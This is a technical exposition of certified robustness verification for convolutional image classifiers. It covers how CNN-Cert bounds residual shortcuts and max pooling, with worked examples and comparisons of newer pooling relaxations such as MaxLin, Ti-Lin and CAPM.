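A block that changes the number of channels or shrinks the image can't add its input directly, because the shapes don't match. The usual solution is a convolution on the shortcut, often with 1-by-1 filters. The derivation of Boopathy and colleagues covers only the unchanged shortcut, but the extension is simple. If the shortcut computes V ∗ Φʳ + c, the block's upper bound becomes

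Φʳ⁺² ≤ (A ∗ Wʳ⁺¹ + V) ∗ Φʳ + A ∗ bʳ⁺¹ + B + c

The filter V replaces the identity I, and its bias is added to the constant term. The bounds do not become looser, because the shortcut is still linear. Batch normalization on the shortcut can be folded into V. A ReLU on the shortcut would need its own bounding lines.

The verifier only has to align the shortcut with the branch's window. Suppose the branch has a 3-by-3 convolution with stride 2 followed by one with stride 1, each with one pixel of padding. By the composition rule for strides and padding, the two act like one layer with a 7-by-7 window, stride 2 and padding 3. A 1-by-1 shortcut with stride 2 and no padding uses the pixel at the centre of that window, so the verifier puts the shortcut's weights there, one for each input channel.

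### Results on residual networks

Boopathy and colleagues tested residual networks on MNIST with two to five blocks. They call them ResNet-2 to ResNet-5, after the number of blocks. These are the ℓ∞ results for ReLU networks, with times for the adaptive version:

| Network | Shared slope | Adaptive lines | Attack distance | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2 | 0.0183 | 0.0197 | 0.0348 | 2.25 |
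| ResNet-3 | 0.0179 | 0.0202 | 0.0423 | 10.04 |
| ResNet-4 | 0.0153 | 0.0166 | 0.0676 | 28.18 |
| ResNet-5 | 0.0061 | 0.0062 | – | 63.87 |

The certified radii are less than half the plain four-layer network's 0.0492, but for ResNet-2 and ResNet-3 loose bounds aren't the main reason. Attacks on these two networks succeeded at average distances of 0.0348 and 0.0423, below the radius that CNN-Cert certified for the plain network. If the averages cover the same images and target classes, this proves that the two residual networks are less robust on those images. This argument doesn't apply to the normalized network, whose attack distance of 0.0785 is above 0.0492.

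On ResNet-2, the certified radius is 57% of the attack distance, a higher share than on any plain convolutional network in the paper. The share drops to 48% with three blocks and 25% with four. As with plain networks, the attack distance rises with depth while the certified radius tends to shrink.

The ResNet-2 results also show why a proven bound is useful. The paper lists scores from CLEVER, which estimates the minimum distortion statistically, without a guarantee. CLEVER's ℓ2 estimate for ResNet-2 is 0.7046, but attacks succeeded at an average distance of 0.2892, so the estimate is at least 2.4 times too high. For ResNet-3, it is at least 2.8 times too high. CNN-Cert's ℓ2 radii, 0.0739 for ResNet-2 and 0.0809 for ResNet-3, are low, but they are proven lower bounds on the minimum distortion.

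The drop from ResNet-4 to ResNet-5 is hard to interpret because the paper gives no attack distance for ResNet-5. It may be due as much to that particular trained network as to depth. With sigmoid instead of ReLU, the ℓ∞ radius rises from 0.0049 with four blocks to 0.0110 with five.

ResNet-5 is also the only network in the paper on which adaptive lines do clearly worse than the shared slope. The radii are almost equal in ℓ∞, but adaptive lines give 0.0283 against 0.0361 in ℓ2 and 0.0525 against 0.0756 in ℓ1. On the three smaller residual networks, adaptive lines gained between 4% and 23%. The reason may be the one seen in the one-neuron block, where a slope chosen without regard to the shortcut can disrupt a cancellation. The paper doesn't explain the result, and adaptive lines can also do worse in networks without a shortcut.

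Certification time grows a little more slowly than the fourth power of depth. Going from two blocks to four makes certification take 12.5 times as long, while fourth-power growth would give a factor of 16. Attacks on ResNet-4 took 35 seconds in ℓ∞, slightly longer than certification, but about 8 seconds in ℓ2, where certification took 28.

These are very small networks. ResNet-5 has ten convolutions in its blocks and classifies 28-by-28 grey images, and the paper doesn't give the number of filters. The 5 counts blocks, whereas the number in a standard name such as ResNet18 counts layers. ResNet18 has eight blocks with two convolutions each and between 64 and 512 filters per layer. If running time kept growing with the fourth power of depth, eight blocks as narrow as those of ResNet-5 would take about seven minutes per image. The later library auto_LiRPA, which computes the same kind of linear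 bounds, includes ResNet18 and ResNeXt among its sample models for CIFAR-10.

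## Max pooling and why its bounds are loose

Many convolutional classifiers also contain max pooling, which divides each channel into small windows, often 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest value in each. This shrinks the arrays and makes the network less sensitive to the exact position of a feature. Unlike batch normalization and residual connections, max pooling isn't linear, so CNN-Cert has to bound it with two pooling planes, which are linear functions of all the inputs in a window, one above their maximum and one below it.

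Average pooling, which outputs the mean of each window, needs no such planes. The mean of four inputs is a convolution with fixed weights of 0.25, so a bound passes through it exactly. Boopathy and colleagues describe only the output's range, from the average of the inputs' lower limits to the average of their upper limits. Keeping the coefficients is better because opposing effects can then cancel.

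### Why a maximum is hard to enclose

A ReLU has one best upper line, but a maximum of several inputs usually has no single best upper plane. Four inputs, each in [0, 1], form a four-dimensional cube with 16 corners. The constant upper bound 1 is exact at 15 of these corners and too high only at the one where all the inputs are 0. The sum of the inputs is also an upper bound. It is exact at the corners where at most one input is 1, but it reaches 4 where all of them are 1. *Set characterizations and convex extensions for geometric convex-hull proofs* (2021) shows that the smaller of these two values is the tightest concave upper bound on the cube. A linear program could impose both planes, but back-substitution needs a single linear function, so the verifier has to pick one before it is clear which combinations of inputs will matter later.

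When the inputs have unequal ranges, the tightest bound can consist of many more planes. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) reports that the computation required to find them all grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Because it deals with networks that pool thousands of values at once, it takes the maximum over small groups first and then merges the results. The exact computation is feasible for a 2-by-2 window, but the verifier would still have to choose one plane.

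Other kinds of verifier also need special rules for pooling. The dual method in Dvijotham and colleagues' *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) can treat one-input activations neuron by neuron, but for max pooling it has to consider the whole window, assuming in turn that each input is the largest. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz note that the max function had received much less attention than the ReLU and still had no standard relaxation.

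### The upper plane

Suppose a pooling window has n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with intermediate bounds lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ. CNN-Cert first discards every input xᵢ for which uᵢ ≤ lⱼ for some other input j, since xᵢ can then never exceed xⱼ. If only one input remains, pooling copies it and the bound is exact. For a small enough ε, this happens in every window where one input is strictly largest before perturbation. If several inputs remain, their highest lower bound, max l, is below their lowest upper bound, min u.

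For the remaining inputs, the upper plane is

U(x) = γ + Σ aᵢ · (xᵢ − lᵢ), where aᵢ = (uᵢ − γ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ)

This equals γ when every input is at its lower limit. If input i then rises to its upper limit while the others stay put, the plane equals uᵢ, which is also the true maximum. So the plane is exact at n corners whatever the value of γ, and γ is the only free choice. CNN-Cert starts from

γ₀ = (Σ uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) − 1) / Σ 1/(uᵢ − lᵢ)

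which is the value at which the slopes aᵢ sum to 1. It then clips this value to the interval between max l and min u:

γ = min{max{γ₀, max l}, min u}

The clipping keeps every slope between 0 and 1. CNN-Cert doesn't explain why the slopes should sum to 1, but this is convenient for the lower plane, which uses the same slopes.

Boopathy and colleagues use the sum s of the fractions (xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) to prove that U is never below the maximum. Each fraction gives the position of xᵢ in its range, from 0 at the lower bound lᵢ to 1 at the upper bound uᵢ.

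1. If s = 1, the point x is a weighted average of the n corners where the plane is exact, and the fractions are the weights. U is linear, so it equals the same weighted average of the corner values. The maximum is a convex function, so it can't be higher than that average.
2. If s > 1, lower the inputs other than the largest until s = 1. The maximum stays the same, and U can't rise because no slope is negative. U is at least the maximum after this change, so it was before.
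3. If s < 1, raise the largest input until s = 1. If it rises by δ, the maximum also rises by δ, while U rises by at most δ because no slope exceeds 1. Again, U is at least the maximum afterwards, so it was before.

Ostrovsky and colleagues give a shorter proof that keeps only the sum's term for the largest input. Dropping the other terms can only lower U. The remaining expression is linear in that input and goes from γ to u as the input goes from l to u. Since γ is at least l, the expression is never less than the input. Both proofs work for any γ between max l and min u.

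In back-substitution, a coefficient on a pooled value becomes n coefficients, one for each input in its pooling window. For a 2-by-2 pool with stride 2, the rule for window growth doubles the width of the neuron's window. The layer before the pool is also twice as wide as the layer after it, so the window covers about the same share of each.

### The lower plane reuses the slopes

Let G be the sum of the slopes aᵢ. The lower plane is

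L(x) = η + Σ aᵢ · (xᵢ − η)

where η = γ if G = 1, η = max u if G > 1, and η = min l if G < 1.

When G = 1, η cancels out and L is a weighted average of the inputs, which can't exceed the largest of them. When G > 1, raising all the inputs by 1 raises their maximum by 1 but raises the plane L by G. The plane therefore stays below the maximum only if it is anchored at the top of the range, so η is the highest upper limit. As the inputs fall from there, the plane drops faster than the maximum.

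CNN-Cert never needs the formula for G < 1 once it has discarded the inputs that can't be the maximum. At γ = max l, the input with the highest lower limit has slope 1 and no other slope is negative, so the slopes sum to at least 1. Raising γ makes the slopes smaller, so the value γ₀ where they sum to exactly 1 can't be below max l. The lower plane is therefore either a weighted average of the inputs, when the slopes sum to 1, or too steep, when they sum to more.

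The bound is always a weighted average when the pool has only two inputs. With three or more, it becomes too steep if their upper limits differ enough. For example, if four inputs all have a lower limit of 0 and three of them share the same upper limit, G exceeds 1 when that limit is more than 1.5 times the fourth input's upper limit. Lower limits of 0 are common when pooling follows a ReLU.

### Four inputs with equal ranges

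For four inputs in [0, 1], γ₀ = (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, which needs no clipping. Every slope is 0.25, so

0.25 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) ≤ max ≤ 0.25 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 0.75

The lower plane is the average of the inputs and has the correct range, [0, 1]. The upper plane reaches 1.75 when all the inputs are 1, although their maximum is 1. For n such inputs it reaches 2 − 1/n, so larger pooling windows make the upper bound slightly looser.

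The constant 1 would be a tighter upper bound wherever the inputs sum to more than 1, which is 23/24 of the cube. It belongs to the same family of planes, since γ = 1 makes every slope 0, but CNN-Cert doesn't use it because its formula requires the slopes to sum to 1. Sharing the slopes makes the upper plane looser here, but not the lower one. A sloped plane still has an advantage over a constant because it allows effects to cancel later.

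Another option is to replace pooling planes with ReLUs. A maximum of two inputs equals x₂ + σ(x₁ − x₂), and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses this kind of identity to turn a four-input maximum into pairwise maxima. With the usual upper line for each ReLU and exact ranges for the two intermediate maxima, the upper bound is 1 plus 0.25 times the sum of the four inputs. This is 0.25 higher than CNN-Cert's plane at every point, so bounding the four inputs together is tighter here.

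### Four inputs with unequal ranges

Now let the inputs range from 0 to 4, 3, 2 and 1. Then γ₀ = 3/(1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.44. This is above the lowest upper limit, so γ = 1. The slopes are 0.75, 0.667, 0.5 and 0, and they sum to G = 1.917, so η = 4. The two planes are

U = 0.75x₁ + 0.667x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 1

L = 0.75x₁ + 0.667x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 3.667

The averages in this table assume that the inputs vary independently and are uniformly distributed over their ranges.

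| | Lowest value | Average | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 0 | 2.43 | 4 |
| Upper plane | 1 | 4.00 | 7 |
| Lower plane | −3.67 | −0.67 | 2.33 |
| x₁ alone | 0 | 2.00 | 4 |
| x₄ alone | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The planes are 4.67 apart everywhere. The true maximum only varies between 0 and 4, so constant bounds of 0 and 4 would be closer together.

Any single input is a valid lower bound, since the maximum is at least as large as each input. All four inputs have a higher minimum and average than CNN-Cert's lower plane, even x₄, which is the least likely to be the largest. But only x₁ is higher at every point. For example, at (4, 3, 2, 0), the lower plane is 2.33 and x₄ is 0. Ostrovsky and colleagues impose all the single-input bounds together in a linear program. Used this way, the bounds are optimal because one of them always equals the maximum.

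Most of the looseness comes from the slopes, and the rest from η. If we keep the slopes and raise the constant as far as possible, it goes from −3.67 to −2.25. The plane then meets the maximum at the point (3, 3, 2) for the first three inputs, where the weighted sum is 5.25 and the maximum is 3. Even this plane, the best one with these slopes, falls well below 0. Dividing the slopes by G would turn the weighted sum into a weighted average, whose minimum is 0.

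A loose pooling plane also affects later layers. Suppose the next neuron adds 1 to this pooled value and applies a ReLU. Its true input lies in [1, 5], so the ReLU is always on. If the four inputs can vary independently, the planes give [−2.67, 8], and the verifier has to relax a ReLU that is linear over its true input range. In a real network, the inputs of a pooling window depend on many of the same pixels, so they may not be able to reach their limits together, which would narrow the range the planes give.

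### LeNet with and without pooling

Boopathy and colleagues tested two versions of LeNet, a small digit classifier modelled on a well-known design from 1998. One has max pooling. The other applies the same convolutions to larger arrays because no pooling shrinks them. These are the MNIST results with adaptive ReLU lines:

| Norm | Version | Certified radius | CLEVER estimate | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
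| ℓ∞ | pooling | 0.0120 | 0.0714 | 0.1705 |
| ℓ∞ | no pooling | 0.0273 | 0.1261 | 0.1240 |
| ℓ2 | pooling | 0.0654 | 1.2580 | 5.1327 |
| ℓ2 | no pooling | 0.2051 | 2.4130 | 3.7831 |
| ℓ1 | pooling | 0.1794 | 5.5241 | 21.6101 |
| ℓ1 | no pooling | 0.6655 | 10.6149 | 22.2273 |

Without pooling, the certified radius is 2.3 times as large in ℓ∞, 3.1 times in ℓ2 and 3.7 times in ℓ1. Boopathy and colleagues suggest that such results give insight into how architecture affects certified robustness, and that CNN-Cert could help people search for more robust networks.

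The difference could also come from loose pooling planes. A search based on certified radii would then favour networks that are easy to verify and might wrongly reject pooling.

The attacks support this second explanation in two of the three norms. They needed 38% more distortion on the pooled network in ℓ∞ and 36% more in ℓ2, but about 3% less in ℓ1. However, max pooling might just make the attack's search less effective. In ℓ∞, the true average minimum distortion lies between 0.0120 and 0.1705 with pooling and between 0.0273 and 0.1240 without it. These intervals overlap, so we can't tell from them which network is more robust.

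By contrast, CLEVER, a statistical estimate without a guarantee, rates the unpooled network as 1.8 to 1.9 times as robust as the pooled one. If that were right, it would explain most of the difference between the certified radii in ℓ∞ but only part of it in the other norms. But CLEVER isn't very reliable here. Its ℓ∞ estimate for the unpooled network is 0.1261, which must be too high because attacks succeeded at a slightly smaller distance. Its ℓ2 error on the smallest residual network was also larger than the difference it reports between the two LeNets.

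The simple Lipschitz bound gives some more evidence that the pooling planes are loose. Taking the maximum over separate windows never enlarges a change to the input, so pooling adds no factor to the product of the layers' norms. In ℓ2, this bound certifies a radius of 0.0600 with pooling and 0.0658 without, a difference of 9%, while CNN-Cert's radius is 68% smaller with pooling. If the Lipschitz baseline handles pooling correctly, the two networks have similar radii under a method that has no pooling planes. The Lipschitz radius is also close to CNN-Cert's ℓ2 radius of 0.0654 on the pooled network, but not on the unpooled one. However, the Lipschitz bound ignores most of what happens inside a network, so it could miss a real difference in robustness.

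Switching from the shared slope to adaptive ReLU lines also helps less on LeNet with pooling, where it increases the radius by 6%, compared with 17% to 23% without pooling. This is consistent with the pooling planes being the main source of error, but the pattern doesn't hold in general, since the same switch increases the radius by 16% to 18% on a larger MNIST network with two pooling layers.

The pooled LeNet has a larger ℓ∞ radius with tanh (0.0170) than with ReLU (0.0120). The order is reversed on the plain four-layer network, where the radius is 0.0223 for tanh and 0.0492 for ReLU. One possible reason is that tanh never exceeds 1, which limits how much the upper bounds in a pooling window can differ. The networks were all trained separately, so the reversal could also come from their weights.

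The two LeNets that Boopathy and colleagues provide are also separate pre-trained models, so they differ in weights as well as architecture. The small sample is less of a concern, because on 100 images instead of 10, the pooled LeNet's certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.0124 and its attack distance is 0.1737, both close to the original figures.

Loose pooling planes seem the more likely main cause. The worked examples show that the planes can be very loose, and the attacks give little sign that pooling makes LeNet less robust. The size of the effect is unclear, and measuring it would require changing the planes while keeping the trained weights. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) attributes loose robustness bounds to CNN-Cert's planes, and both it and *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional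 Neural Networks* (2024) propose tighter ones. The choice of verifier can matter a lot for networks with max pooling. In *CAPM*, Bai et al. (2025) report a case where their method verified 98% and three others verified 76%, 73% and 8%, though these methods differ in more than their treatment of pooling.

### Larger networks with pooling

The paper's seven-layer MNIST network with pooling has two max pooling layers and four convolutional layers, two with 32 filters and two with 64. Its certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.0079, and attacks succeeded at an average distance of 0.1902, 24 times that radius. On the plain seven-layer network with five filters per layer, the attack distance is 5.6 times the certified radius. More filters also widened the gap on plain networks, and Boopathy and colleagues didn't test the larger network without pooling, so the results don't separate the effect of pooling from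 that of the extra filters.

Certifying this network took about 190 seconds per image. Pooling doesn't make it slow, since CNN-Cert took about 9.5 seconds on the LeNet with pooling and 10 to 12 seconds on the one without. Pooling planes take little computation, and the smaller arrays after them save some work.

The largest test was a seven-layer network of the same kind on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64 colour photographs in 200 classes. The certified radii are tiny:

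| Norm | Shared slope | Adaptive lines | CLEVER estimate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0056 | 5,492 |
| ℓ2 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.4329 | 5,344 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0038 | 0.0048 | 7.1665 | 5,346 |

If pixel values span a range of 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0003 is less than a tenth of one grey level out of 255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so the certificate, although mathematically valid, doesn't rule out any change that someone could make to a stored photograph.

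The average ℓ∞ attack distance was 0.4773, about 1,600 times the certified radius. Part of that gap probably comes from the attack rather than from loose bounds. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.5 is enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, so a perturbation of 0.4773 is very inefficient, and the minimum distortion is probably much smaller. If CLEVER's estimate of 0.0056 is right, the minimum distortion is only about 19 times the certified radius.

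Each image took about an hour and a half, so the ten test images took roughly 15 hours for each norm. Certifying 10,000 images at that speed would take about 21 months.

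## Better pooling planes tested inside CNN-Cert

*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) measures the effect of loose pooling planes inside CNN-Cert by changing only the planes and keeping the trained network, the images and the ReLU lines the same. It compares CNN-Cert's own planes with those of MaxLin, the method it introduces, and Ti-Lin, another newer method. On some networks, MaxLin's planes double the certified radius.

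### One formula for four upper planes

DeepPoly, a verifier that Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2019, has a simple rule for pooling. If one input's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others, DeepPoly passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise, it uses the highest upper limit in the window as a constant upper bound and the input with the highest lower limit as the lower bound.

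The rules for Ti-Lin and MaxLin look more complicated, with four cases and two cases respectively. But all these upper planes, including CNN-Cert's, fit one formula:

U(x) = γ + Σ max(uᵢ − γ, 0)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ)

This is CNN-Cert's formula, except that an input whose upper limit is below γ gets slope 0 instead of a negative slope. This allows γ to exceed the lowest upper limit, which is its maximum in CNN-Cert. The short proof by Ostrovsky and colleagues also works for any γ that is at least the highest lower limit. The only new case is when the largest input has slope 0, and then γ alone is at least as large as that input.

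The methods differ only in their choice of γ. Ti-Lin uses the third-highest upper limit, so its plane slopes in at most two inputs. MaxLin uses the second-highest, so its plane slopes in one input. DeepPoly's constant corresponds to the highest. If a lower limit is above the value Ti-Lin or MaxLin would choose, the method uses that lower limit instead.

For the four inputs from the previous section, which range from 0 to 4, 3, 2 and 1, the upper planes are:

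| Method | γ | Upper plane | Average | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | 1 | 0.75x₁ + 0.667x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 1 | 4.0 | 7 |
| Ti-Lin | 2 | 0.5x₁ + 0.333x₂ + 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| MaxLin | 3 | 0.25x₁ + 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| DeepPoly | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| True maximum | – | – | 2.43 | 4 |

The averages again assume independent, uniformly distributed inputs.

### A single input as the lower plane

Ti-Lin and MaxLin both use the input whose range has the highest midpoint as the lower plane. In the example this is x₁, which averages 2.0, whereas CNN-Cert's lower plane averages −0.67. The distance between the upper and lower planes shrinks from 4.67 to an average of 1.5.

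No lower plane can have a higher average. The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the box's midpoint, where the true maximum is the highest of the inputs' midpoints. A valid lower plane can't exceed that value, and the chosen input reaches it.

DeepPoly's choice can be worse. In the example, all four lower limits are 0, so its rule doesn't determine which input to use. Picking x₄ would give an average of only 0.5. Such ties are common when pooling follows a ReLU. Ostrovsky and colleagues avoid the choice in their verifier CNN-Abs by imposing all the single-input bounds together, but back-substitution needs a single plane.

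The new planes also help with the neuron from the previous section that adds 1 to the pooled value and applies a ReLU. CNN-Cert's planes bounded the ReLU's input to [−2.67, 8]. Ti-Lin's give [1, 6], and MaxLin's give the exact range, [1, 5]. With either new method, the verifier can prove that this ReLU is always on.

### Equal volume, different peaks

*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2025), the published Ti-Lin paper, calls a pair of planes neuron-wise tightest if the volume between them is as small as possible over the box of inputs. It proves that Ti-Lin's planes have this property. For the upper plane, the proof uses two opposite corners of the box:

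1. At the first corner x₁ is at its upper limit of 4, and at the opposite corner x₂ is at its upper limit of 3. The true maximum is at least 4 at the first and at least 3 at the second.
2. A valid upper plane must be at least as high at both corners.
3. The midpoint of the box lies halfway between them, so the plane's value there is at least (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5.

Ti-Lin's and MaxLin's planes both have exactly this value at the midpoint, and the match isn't specific to this example. If γ rises by a small amount, the constant term rises by the same amount, while each sloping input's contribution at the midpoint falls by half of it. The average therefore falls with three or more sloping inputs, stays the same with two, and rises with one. This makes it lowest for every γ between the third-highest and second-highest upper limits. Ti-Lin and MaxLin are at the two ends of this range.

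So MaxLin's planes are neuron-wise tightest too, although neither paper describes them that way. The two methods' planes differ in their peaks. Ti-Lin's plane reaches 5 when x₁ and x₂ are both at their upper limits, while MaxLin's never goes above 4, the highest value the true maximum can take. If the next neuron subtracts 4.5 from the pooled value, MaxLin's bound is enough to prove that the neuron's ReLU is always off. Ti-Lin's bound allows the ReLU's input to be as high as 0.5, so the verifier has to enclose the ReLU between two lines.

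Ti-Lin's plane is lower than MaxLin's in exactly half of the box, where x₁/4 + x₂/3 is less than 1. It can therefore give the better final bound when the two inputs can't both be high in the same image.

### The ReLU and the pool as one block

Pooling usually follows an activation, whose linear bounds also add error, so the MaxLin paper analyses the ReLU and the pool together. It calls a plane block-wise tightest if it minimises the volume over the inputs of the ReLUs instead of the inputs of the pool. Its theorem states that MaxLin's upper plane has this property when the verifier bounds each ReLU from above with the usual line, u/(u − l) · (y − l).

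One step of the proof is wrong because it equates the plane's value at half the upper limits with half its value at the upper limits. These are equal only if the plane has no constant term. In the example, the first value is 3.5 for MaxLin's plane and the second is 2.

With the step corrected, Ti-Lin's and MaxLin's planes tie. Suppose the four ReLU inputs range over [−4, 4], [−3, 3], [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. At the midpoint of this box, the ReLUs' upper lines give 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which is also the midpoint of the pool's inputs. Both planes have the value 3.5 there. MaxLin's plane has the smallest block volume, as the theorem says, but Ti-Lin's has the same volume.

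This assumes that the verifier uses the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. If it takes the lower limits from the ReLU's lower line instead, they can fall below zero. With the shared slope of 0.5, the pool's inputs would range over [−2, 4], [−1.5, 3], [−1, 2] and [−0.5, 1]. The averages over the block are then 4.0 for Ti-Lin and 3.67 for MaxLin. This may be why MaxLin had the smallest block volume when the MaxLin paper compared the methods on randomly drawn limits.

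### The controlled test

For the main comparison, MaxLin and Ti-Lin ran inside CNN-Cert, with identical bounds for the activations. The test covered 15 pooled networks in three norms, using 10 random images per network. These are some of the ℓ∞ results:

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin | MaxLin's gain over CNN-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.01318 | 0.01837 | 0.02083 | 58% |
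| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 | 111% |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.00847 | 0.01221 | 0.01666 | 97% |
| LeNet, ReLU | 0.01204 | 0.01864 | 0.02093 | 74% |
| LeNet, sigmoid | 0.01684 | 0.02042 | 0.02567 | 52% |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 | 47% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 | 66% |

In all 45 comparisons, MaxLin certifies the largest average radius and CNN-Cert the smallest. The tests use only ten images, but they run every method on the same networks, and such a consistent order is unlikely to come from the choice of images. The size of the gain is less certain, because the paper gives only averages.

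The larger radii take about the same time to compute. On the five-layer MNIST network, CNN-Cert's planes took 8.4 minutes per image and MaxLin's took 7.8. On Tiny ImageNet, the times were 185 and 186 minutes, respectively. Choosing the planes requires only sorting the limits in each window.

MaxLin's radii are also proved, so they show how loose the original ones were. On the five-layer MNIST network, CNN-Cert's average radius was less than half of the average minimum distortion, whose exact value is unknown. MaxLin's upper plane differs from Ti-Lin's only in its tilt, not in its average over the pool's inputs. Yet the change adds 49% to the radius on this network and only 4% on Tiny ImageNet, so volume alone is a poor guide to the final result.

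The test also explains much of why LeNet's certified radius is so small with pooling. The radius without pooling was 2.3 times as large in the ℓ∞ norm, and MaxLin's planes reduce this factor to 1.3. The factor falls from 3.1 to 1.7 in ℓ2 and from 3.7 to 2.1 in ℓ1. The old planes account for more than half of the difference in radius in ℓ∞ and about a third in the other two norms. The remaining difference could be real, or it could come from looseness in MaxLin's planes.

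The newer test gives two figures for CNN-Cert that differ from those Boopathy and colleagues published. For the pooled LeNet with tanh, it gives a radius of 0.0061 instead of 0.0170. Its figure for the sigmoid version is 0.0168, so the labels may be swapped in one of the papers. If the newer labels are right, pooling doesn't reverse the order of tanh and ReLU after all.

On Tiny ImageNet, CNN-Cert's radius is 0.00077 in the newer test, while Boopathy and colleagues reported 0.0003. Different images or target classes might explain the gap, but it is large enough that only radii from the same test are comparable. MaxLin's radius of 0.00128 is only a third of one grey level, so it doesn't certify the network against any change to an ordinary image file.

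*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed Ti-Lin's least-volume planes and reported gains of more than 200% over CNN-Cert on pooled networks. In the published 2025 version, the largest gain inside CNN-Cert is 69%, which agrees with the MaxLin test and is the better figure to use.

### Tests in other verifiers

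CNN-Cert's planes are a weak baseline, so it is useful to compare the new ones with better alternatives. 3DCertify, a verifier for point clouds, builds on DeepPoly. It uses the double description method, an algorithm that converts between the corners and faces of a polytope, to list many candidate upper planes, then picks the best one.

The MaxLin paper compares all three on 11 networks inside ERAN, the software framework that contains DeepPoly. MaxLin's radii are 14% to 62% larger than DeepPoly's. They are 1% to 6% larger than 3DCertify's on nine networks, 40% larger on one and 1% smaller on one. MaxLin's advantage over 3DCertify is mostly speed. It runs 1.2 to 5.1 times faster because it doesn't have to search.

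The Ti-Lin paper reports certified accuracy instead, which is the share of correctly classified images that a verifier can prove robust at a fixed ℓ∞ radius. In these runs, all the methods used DeepPoly's framework:

| Network | Radius | Images | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Conv MaxPool | 2/255 | 81 | 39.5% | 50.6% | 53.1% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 3/255 | 94 | 79.8% | 86.2% | 89.4% |
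| MNIST, 8 layers | 2/255 | 99 | 38.4% | 70.7% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR, 4 layers | 0.001 | 27 | 59.3% | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR, 8 layers | 0.001 | 12 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On the eight-layer MNIST network, Ti-Lin's planes double DeepPoly's certified accuracy. An attack failed on 99% of the images, so loose bounds may still be lowering Ti-Lin's certified accuracy by up to 21 percentage points.

The CIFAR rows are less reliable. According to the paper, the tests used the correctly classified images among the first 100, and the five networks taken from CNN-Cert have accuracies of 68% to 76%. About 70 images per network should have qualified, but only 12 to 29 did. The tests may have scaled the images differently than training did.

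This also affects the paper's headline figure, a gain of 78.6 percentage points over α,β-CROWN, a verifier that splits uncertain ReLUs into an on case and an off case. The figure comes from a test on 14 images with a six-layer CIFAR network, where α,β-CROWN verified one image with its own planes, eight with MaxLin's and 12 with Ti-Lin's. The order is the same on a larger sample of 99 images with a five-layer MNIST network, where certified accuracy is 9.1% with α,β-CROWN's own planes, 68.7% with MaxLin's and 85.9% with Ti-Lin's.

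So Ti-Lin beats MaxLin once the verifier splits ReLUs, the reverse of their order inside CNN-Cert. The shape of the planes may explain this. If a split turns off the neuron behind x₁ or x₂, then x₁/4 + x₂/3 can't exceed 1, and Ti-Lin's plane is nowhere above MaxLin's, provided the verifier keeps the original planes after the split. The Ti-Lin paper shows one case consistent with this, in which MaxLin's bound is better before any splitting and Ti-Lin's overtakes it after several rounds. The paper also proposes Hybrid-Lin, which uses Ti-Lin's plane only where all the ReLUs in a window are exact and MaxLin's elsewhere.

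The ranking depends on the test, as results on point clouds show. A PointNet, a classifier for such data, pools over all its points at once. With 128 points, the MaxLin paper reports certified accuracies of 2.3% for Ti-Lin, 4.5% for DeepPoly, 11.4% for 3DCertify and 14.8% for MaxLin. Ti-Lin may do worse than DeepPoly's constant here because Ti-Lin has a higher peak. But in the Ti-Lin paper's own tests on PointNets with 16 to 64 points, Ti-Lin always does at least as well as DeepPoly and 3DCertify.

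### A maximum as a chain of ReLUs

CAPM, the method of Bai et al., doesn't use a pooling plane at all. It applies the ReLU identity from the previous section to one input at a time and keeps a running maximum, which starts at 0 because the inputs come from ReLUs:

new maximum = old maximum + σ(next input − old maximum)

After the last input, the running maximum is the output of the pool. The only nonlinear part of each step is a ReLU, so the usual lines apply. These lines depend on the range of the difference inside the ReLU. CAPM finds that range by subtracting the known limits, because a separate back-substitution would be slow. If the running maximum lies in [0, 4] and the next input in [0, 3], the next input minus the running maximum lies in [−4, 3].

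When this chain takes the example's four inputs from the widest range to the narrowest, its upper bound averages 4.1 and peaks at 5.42. The average is slightly worse than that of any of the four planes, because each ReLU adds some error. The opposite order gives an average of 4.01 and a peak of 5.69. The lower bound is much better than CNN-Cert's. With shared-slope lines, it is a weighted average of the inputs and never falls below 0.

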